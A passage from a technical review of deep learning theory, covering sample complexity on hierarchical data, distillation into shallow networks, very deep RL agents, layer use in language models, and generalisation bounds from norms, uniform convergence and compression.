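
Cagnetta and colleagues trained all layers together with SGD, using networks wide enough to fit the training data completely. They counted the examples needed to reduce the error to a tenth of random guessing's. For convolutional networks whose windows matched the tree, the count was close to the number of classes times $q^H$. The table applies this formula to eight classes, eight symbols, $s = 2$ and $q = 8$.

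| Levels $H$ | Symbols in the input | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 32,768 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of examples only by eight.

Shallow networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, even to reduce their error to 70% of that of guessing. Cagnetta and colleagues report this only for two levels, varying the number of symbols, so exponential growth with input length is a plausible extrapolation.

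Deep networks could learn the task without matching the tree. Fully connected networks did so, but they needed about $s^H$ times as many examples, where $s^H$ is the number of input symbols. With three levels, that was roughly 33,000 examples out of 17 million possible inputs. Making these networks deeper than the hierarchy changed little. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, fully connected networks did badly at every depth tried. The two results may be compatible, because multiplying the number of examples by the number of inputs is manageable for eight symbols but much less so for an image of 1,024 pixels.

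The formula follows from the fact that, for any given label, pairs of symbols with the same parent occur equally often, which Ren, Dandi and colleagues also use in their proof. In the example with three levels, the frequencies of pairs with different parents typically differ by about 35%. With 4,096 examples, each combination of a pair and a label occurs about eight times, which gives a random error of $1/\sqrt{8}$, also about 35%. With fewer examples, the random error hides the differences.

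To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that no pair was more common under one label than under another. Even convolutional networks with the right windows had accuracy close to chance after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks also failed when training kept them close to their initial parameters, so they could only reweight fixed features.

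Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks had learned the hidden structure by replacing pairs of symbols with other pairs from the same parent and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. In networks trained on enough examples, the activations changed little from the second layer on. From the third layer on, they also changed little under the corresponding exchanges one level up. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find a compositional solution without access to the intermediate symbols, at least for noise-free data that really are hierarchical.

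The experiments support only part of the prediction about local dimension. The number of examples grows polynomially with input length, as predicted, but each additional level multiplies it by $q$, whereas in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem the hardest node sets the rate. The three rule tables in the example have 64 entries each, so a few hundred examples would in principle contain enough information to determine them, but the networks needed thousands. They needed more because the label correlates only weakly with the lowest level, which makes learning difficult, and not because of the number of inputs to each node.

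In a simplified calculation with a single gradient step, weight sharing did not reduce the number of examples needed. Pooling the counts from all positions shrinks the noise, but it shrinks the differences between pairs by the same factor, because each position has its own frequencies. This favours the view that locality matters more than weight sharing, although sharing may help more in natural images, where the same edge detector is useful everywhere.

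Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 rules, it gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence because the numbers of levels and rules were reasonable guesses, and five levels with 15 rules would give 7.6 million examples.

### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

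A shallow network may predict badly because it can't represent a good function or because training doesn't find one. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) separated the two possibilities on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings in which the task is to identify the phonemes (the distinct sounds of speech). They trained nine deep convolutional networks on the correct labels and averaged their outputs. They then trained a shallow network, without the labels, to reproduce the averages on the 1.1 million training inputs.

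| Network | Training target | Parameters | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Deep convolutional | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine deep convolutional networks | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| Shallow, 8,000 units | outputs of the nine networks | 12 million | 21.6% |
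| Shallow, 400,000 units | outputs of the nine networks | 180 million | 20.0% |

The shallow network with 8,000 units improved from 23.1% to 21.6%, slightly better than the fully connected deep network of the same size. The shallow network could therefore represent the better function, but training on the labels had not found it. Ba and Caruana point out that the outputs of a trained network contain more information than the labels, because a label gives only one sound and the outputs also show which other sounds were nearly as likely.

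The imitation experiments show that a function learned by a deep network need not be hard for a shallow one to represent. This is consistent with the depth separations, which concern particular functions and do not imply that speech recognition is one of them. It does count against using the success of deep networks as evidence for such a separation. However, the experiments measured average error on speech, and two networks with the same error rate can compute different functions. The inputs had also passed through hand-designed filters, which may have done some of the local processing.

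The shallow network trained to imitate the convolutional network had nearly 14 times as many parameters and still did slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana found that networks without convolution did badly whatever their depth, so they gave the shallow imitator one convolutional layer. With 30,000 additional units and about a million images labelled by the deep networks, it came close to networks with several convolutional layers.

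*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) revisited the CIFAR-10 experiment with stronger teachers and limited the imitators to about as many parameters as the teacher. The imitators came close to the teacher's accuracy only if they had several convolutional layers, though they did not need to be as deep as the teacher. For image recognition, some depth together with locality therefore seems to matter for representation as well as learning.

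### Very deep networks in reinforcement learning

More recent experiments vary depth over a much larger range. Networks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting in an environment, typically have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals without demonstrations or a designed reward. One network chooses the actions. Others, together called the critic, learn to identify which future states belong to the same attempt as a given action. Wang and colleagues used residual connections, which add the input of each block of layers to the block's output and make very deep networks trainable.

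Agents with networks of up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long near the goal as agents with four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as long in long mazes, and more than 50 times as long in some tasks with a humanoid robot. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal with four layers and walked upright with 16. With 256 layers, it learned to vault a wall in a maze, and performance still improved when the critic had 1,024 layers.

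In all three environments tested, a network with eight layers of 256 units also outperformed four-layer networks with up to 2,048 units per layer. The deeper network has about half a million weights between its hidden layers, compared with 12.6 million in the widest four-layer network.

A deeper agent explores better and so collects better data, which makes it hard to tell how much depth helps a network learn from given data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a single agent. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improved both the data and what the network could learn from them.

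Wang and colleagues trained agents in a U-shaped maze only on start-goal pairs at most three units apart, then tested them on goals up to six units away. Four-layer networks reached only the nearest test goal, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest. The deeper networks appear to combine short routes into longer ones.

Depth did not help with every training method, however. It helped little or not at all when the agents learned from a fixed data set. With temporal-difference methods, which learn by comparing successive predictions of future reward, extra layers had no effect or made performance worse. The tasks and the functions a network can represent were similar whether or not depth helped, so representation alone cannot explain the gains. Nobody has measured whether the best policies in these tasks are compositional functions with few inputs per node.

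### Whether language models compose in their layers

If a language model answers a question in several steps within one pass, each step needs the result of the one before, so later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the model's later computations changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on how the model processed later words. These layers mostly refined the prediction of the next word.

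Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used more layers for questions with more steps or for harder mathematics problems. They also fitted linear maps between the activations of two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Among 132 open models, however, the deeper ones generally scored higher even after they controlled for other aspects of size, so depth still helps in some way.

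Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions for Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the shift from building new features to refining existing ones came between layers 43 and 46 of 64 for both everyday language and competition mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth, which suggests that their gains come from the steps they write out. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. In one small model, a measure put the transition at layer 1 for one task and layer 24 for another.

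*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test with a less negative result. It used short family stories that require between two and ten steps of reasoning, such as working out that Juan is Kenneth's grandson. The answer is always a single word, so the model can't write down intermediate results. In some of the larger models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, plausible answers emerged several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Models also generally used more layers to combine information from different words when a story required more steps. The pattern was clearer after further training on the task, and strongest when that training did not have to preserve the models' general language ability.

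Pruning experiments also suggest that the later layers matter. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the early layers matter most for retrieval, while the middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning. The effect of pruning depends strongly on the task, the measure and the model.

The approximation theorems still hold, because they guarantee only that a deep network can compose intermediate results, not that training will produce one that does. Training clearly matters. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, but further training of a Llama model mostly did not change its behaviour.

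A design that repeats the same layers may encourage composition more. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, applied one block of layers repeatedly, so the network can use more steps on a harder problem without more parameters. On a graph task, this network solved problems that required more steps than any in its training data, while ordinary fixed-depth transformers barely managed to. Supervising every intermediate step made this extrapolation worse in networks of width 256 or more. Intermediate values can make a function learnable, as the parity example showed, but they don't guarantee that a network will continue the procedure past the lengths it was trained on.

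## Generalisation bounds computed for real networks

Experiments show which trained networks predict well, and a generalisation bound can help explain why. It guarantees that, for most possible training sets, a model's average error on new data exceeds its average training error by at most a certain amount. The difference between these errors is the generalisation gap. A bound is vacuous if it is weaker than what we already know. A classical bound on the gap of a ReLU network with $h$ layers of $W$ units, trained on $M$ examples, is of order $hW/\sqrt{M}$. For five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples, that is about 21, ignoring constants. The bound therefore allows a gap of 2,100 percentage points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

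### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Random labels have no connection with the images, so there is no pattern to learn. The networks still fitted them almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than on the true labels. The table gives the results for training without weight decay or randomly cropped images.

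| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

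On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Memorising labels does not require depth. Zhang and colleagues proved that a shallow ReLU network with $2M+d$ parameters can fit any labels on any $M$ distinct inputs. The network projects the inputs onto a direction along which they all have different positions, and each input has a unit that switches on just before its position. Only the first unit is active at the first input, so its output coefficient can be set to match the first label. Two units are active at the second input, so the second coefficient can be set to correct the remaining error, and so on. For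 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 parameters.

The experiment shows that a bound on the gap cannot explain these results if it depends only on the network's architecture and the number of examples. Such a bound would also have to hold for random labels, where the gap of the Inception network is 90 percentage points, so it could not be below 0.9, although the gap on the true labels is only 14 points. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs, have the same problem. If the networks fit random labels, the complexity of the class is close to its maximum.

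Training found functions that fit random labels, so it is not confined to a small and simple part of the functions a network can represent. Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated fits, explains little of the generalisation. Random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

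A bound can still pass this test if it depends on the labels or the trained weights. Mhaskar and Poggio's exact-fitting theorems pass because their bounds grow with the noise in the labels.

### Test error that falls twice

A bound that increases with the number of parameters also fails to describe how test error can fall as a network grows past the point of exact fit. Belkin and colleagues trained only the output coefficients in their random-feature experiment, where test error peaked and then fell again. They found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a shallow network on 4,000 images of digits. The peak was at about 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), because the network has to match ten outputs for each image. Random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees, also produced similar curves.

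By the same count, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many networks for that task have. Belkin and colleagues therefore thought the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for ImageNet. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that theorists can calculate the whole double-descent curve for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but that there is still no complete theory.

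### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Some divide the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by $\sqrt{M}$, like the estimation error of norm-constrained networks. Others use the layers' spectral norms (the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector), multiplied by the distance the weights moved during training.

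Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with the number of training examples $M$. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits, using one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly with a wide margin. The test error fell like $M^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew like $M^{0.68}$. With 16 times as many examples, the test error was about 70% lower and the bounds were almost seven times as large. The bounds grew because the weights had to move further to fit more examples, and this outweighed the division by $\sqrt{M}$. Larger batches reduced the problem.

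Jiang and colleagues compared many such measures in a large experiment in 2020. *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the norm-based bounds were negatively correlated with test error, so networks with worse bounds tended to predict better. Galanti and colleagues suspect that the loss function is the cause. Those networks were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which keeps falling as the weights grow even after every example is classified correctly. That can't be the whole reason, because Nagarajan and Kolter found that the weights also moved further with more data under squared loss.

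### A bound for networks with few inputs per unit

Galanti, Poggio and colleagues asked whether compositional sparsity also helps a network generalise. Earlier norm-based bounds treat a convolutional layer as one large matrix. If the layer applies a filter at 225 positions, the matrix contains 225 copies of the filter, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{225} = 15$ times the filter's. These factors multiply across layers. The bound of Galanti and colleagues uses only the norm of the filter, or the largest norm of any unit in the layer if the units do not share weights.

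The proof works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces a unit by the worst of its $k$ inputs, which multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{k}$ and by the norm of the unit's weights. In a binary tree with 1,024 inputs, the ten factors of $\sqrt{2}$ multiply to 32. But each path through the tree ends at a single pixel, and if no pixel dominates, a pixel's size is about 1/32 of the length of the image vector, which cancels the factor of 32. For this tree, the bound is about six million times smaller than the one that treats the layers as full matrices. The proof doesn't rely on weight sharing, which supports the view that locality matters more than sharing.

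If each unit in $h$ layers has $k$ inputs and every pixel has size about 1, the bound on the error rate of a network that fits its training data perfectly is roughly

$$\frac{\rho+1}{\sqrt{M}}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{2h\ln(2k)}\Big)\,\sqrt{k^{h}},$$

plus a smaller term. Here $\rho$ is the product of the filter norms, with the spectral norm for the last layer.

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell apart two classes of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. They used squared loss and limited the size of the weights by fixing the norm of every layer except the last and applying weight decay to the last. The table shows their results for a network with four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and about 247,000 parameters.

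| Examples $M$ | $\rho$ | $\rho/\sqrt{M}$ | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99 | 4.45 | 0.182 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.013 |
| 182,394 | 65 | 0.15 | 0.003 |

The product $\rho$ stays almost constant once there are a few thousand examples, so $\rho/\sqrt{M}$ falls as the data grow, which is the right trend. Nagarajan and Kolter found that earlier bounds lacked this trend, although they trained their networks without weight decay.

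Galanti and colleagues call the bounds "almost non-vacuous" in their abstract, but the values in the table are $\rho/\sqrt{M}$, which omits two factors of the full bound. Even $\rho/\sqrt{M}$ is about 50 times the measured gap in the last row. For four layers of 3-by-3 filters, the first missing factor, $\sqrt{k^h}$, is $\sqrt{9^4} = 81$, and the second, which contains the logarithm, is about 6. With pixels of size about 1, the full bound for the last row is therefore around 80, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below the 50% error of guessing would take billions of examples. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, whereas this network misclassified about 3% of its training images. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the bounds are "not practical in general".

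### Why uniform convergence may fail

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was the method of proof, not the choice of norm. Most bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that for all but a few training sets, every function in a class has nearly the same error on the training set as on new data. A smaller class gives a better bound, so they considered the smallest class that could work, which contains only the functions that training produces. They showed that uniform convergence can fail even for this class.

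Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and a great many that contain only noise. The classifier takes one step of gradient descent on 1,000 training examples with a million noise coordinates each. Its output on a new example, multiplied by the correct label, is then 4 from the signal plus a random amount of about 1 from the noise, so the sign is wrong for only about one new example in 25,000. On a training example, the result is about 36, because the classifier's weights also contain that example's noise, which adds about 32.

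Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes the stored noise contribute $-32$ instead of 32. The result is about $-28$, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed data set is just as probable as the original, and a uniform convergence bound cannot exclude all such sets as improbable. The bound must hold for a classifier with almost no error on new data and 100% error on a typical sample, so the best bound that uniform convergence can give on the gap is close to 1.

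Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a shallow ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions near the training points. The spiky fits in Mhaskar and Poggio's theorems have a similar shape.

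Nagarajan and Kolter note that, despite these examples, uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with weight decay. They also note that their argument does not apply to one-sided bounds, which limit only how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. They are not aware of an easy way to prove such a bound with existing tools.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) gets around the problem by comparing the learned classifier with a related one that fits the training data less closely but is easier to control. In the linear example, averaging over the noise leaves a classifier that uses only the few signal coordinates. Uniform convergence works well for that classifier, and a separate bound covers how often the noise changes an answer. The approach works in the paper's examples, but it requires knowing which part of the classifier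 is noise, and finding that part is most of the difficulty for a trained deep network.

### Bounds from short descriptions

The bounds that do give useful numbers for large networks mostly measure how far a network can be compressed. They start with a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, that assigns a string of bits to every possible model. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on $M$ examples is more than $t$ below its true error rate is at most $e^{-2Mt^2}$. We can allow a model with a $b$-bit description a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-b}$. If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model therefore satisfies

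$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} .$$

With 60,000 training examples, describing a network by writing out its million 32-bit parameters gives a bound of about 13.6 on the generalisation gap. A bound of 0.1 requires a description of about 1,700 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea by replacing the code with a prior, a probability distribution over models fixed in advance. A model with a $b$-bit description has a prior probability of about $2^{-b}$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress of these bounds. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for networks whose weights are drawn at random. Later work compressed networks trained on ImageNet, and by 2022 the bound on the error rate of an image classifier called MobileViT was 40.9%. This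 is a real guarantee, since guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error rate of 99.9%.

Most of these bounds hold for a compressed or randomised version of the network, not the original. If Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture is right, that may be why they work, because compression would remove the tiny distortions that make uniform convergence fail.

### Bounds for language models

Language models need a different formula, because their loss has no upper limit and the words of a text are not independent. Finzi and colleagues published a bound in 2025 in which the expected loss per token (a word or part of a word) exceeds the training loss by at most

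$$C\ln V + (\Sigma+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{b\ln 2}{M},$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $M$ the number of training tokens, $b$ the length of the model's description and $\Sigma$ a measure of how much the loss varies.

Suppose a model has 20 training tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for using computing power efficiently, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the description takes four bits per parameter, $C$ is 0.14 and the bound on the gap is about 2.0, leaving out $\Sigma$. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8, so the bound is informative. But it stays at 2.0 however large the model is, because the numbers of bits and tokens grow in proportion.

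In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found much shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text, a teacher model trained on real data selects one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the same starting model and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record which ones the teacher selected. This takes few bits when the two models assign similar probabilities to text. If the student gives two possible next words equal probability and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%, recording the selection takes about 0.03 bits on average, while recording the word itself takes one bit.

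For models trained on the recommended amount of data, the code takes about one bit per parameter. In the example above, this would lower the bound on the gap from 2.0 to about 0.6. Larger models need fewer bits per parameter, so the bound tightens with scale. If the trend continues, the bound on the gap will shrink to zero. Qiu and colleagues report that their bound beats the previous best ones, which relied on rounding the weights to four bits, even if rounding is assumed not to make the model worse. The code also reflects memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass.

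The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, the model trained in the ordinary way. Writing out the code would also take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues only calculate its length.

Other work applies such bounds to later stages of building a system. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers models that improve by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The pretrained model is fixed beforehand, so only the change in its weights has to be described. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the choice of a prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits, which gives a vacuous bound with 100 examples. If a prior that favours plausible prompts reduces this to 40 bits, the bound is about 0.4.

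### Simplicity as an explanation

These results are consistent with an explanation that does not involve depth. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that predicting well after fitting the training data exactly requires only a flexible class of models, a loss that penalises training errors and a preference for simpler models among those that fit. Belkin and colleagues gave the same kind of explanation for double descent.

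Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that calling a model simple, as this account does, does not explain why it should predict well. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and theorems connect it to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer account, it is a property of a single model and depends on the language used to describe that model. Even counting parameters can mislead, since the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter, yet for suitable inputs they can reproduce any pattern of signs.

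The compression bounds answer part of this objection, because they are theorems about individual models and the code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. But the bounds are small only if some model with a short description fits the data, and they don't explain why real data should allow this. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about PAC-Bayes compression bounds, and they consider whether the explanation might lie in the world itself or in how people assemble data sets.

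Compositional sparsity could supply such a reason. Suppose the target is a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates on 1,000 input bits. Describing one gate takes about 26 bits, four for its type and 11 for each input, so describing the circuit takes about 26,000. With about 900,000 examples, any circuit of this size that fits them all has an error rate of at most about 10% on new inputs. This argument gives no method for finding the circuit, and it counts gates regardless of how many layers they form.

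### Whether any of these bounds favours depth

Bounds that count parameters or multiply norms tend to get worse with depth. Nagarajan and Kolter note that most norm-based bounds for the original network grow exponentially with the number of layers, even though deeper networks often predict better.

Galanti and colleagues found the opposite trend on handwritten digits. As they added convolutional layers, $\rho/\sqrt{M}$ generally fell, along with the measured gap. But each additional layer of 3-by-3 filters multiplies the theorem's factor $\sqrt{k^h}$ by 3, so the full bound improves only if $\rho$ falls more than threefold per layer.

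The language-model bounds do not isolate the effect of depth. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models have shorter descriptions at the same loss, but they compared models by number of parameters. The norm-constrained rates of Huang and colleagues improve when the target is compositional, but they describe how the error shrinks as the data grow, without the constants needed to compute a value for a trained network.

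A bound would have to explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which extra fully connected layers helped little on the true labels and the convolutional design helped a great deal. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Poggio and colleagues showed the same pattern. The bound of Galanti and colleagues distinguishes sparse networks from fully connected ones, but its values are far too large to account for generalisation gaps of 14 points in one network and 49 in another.
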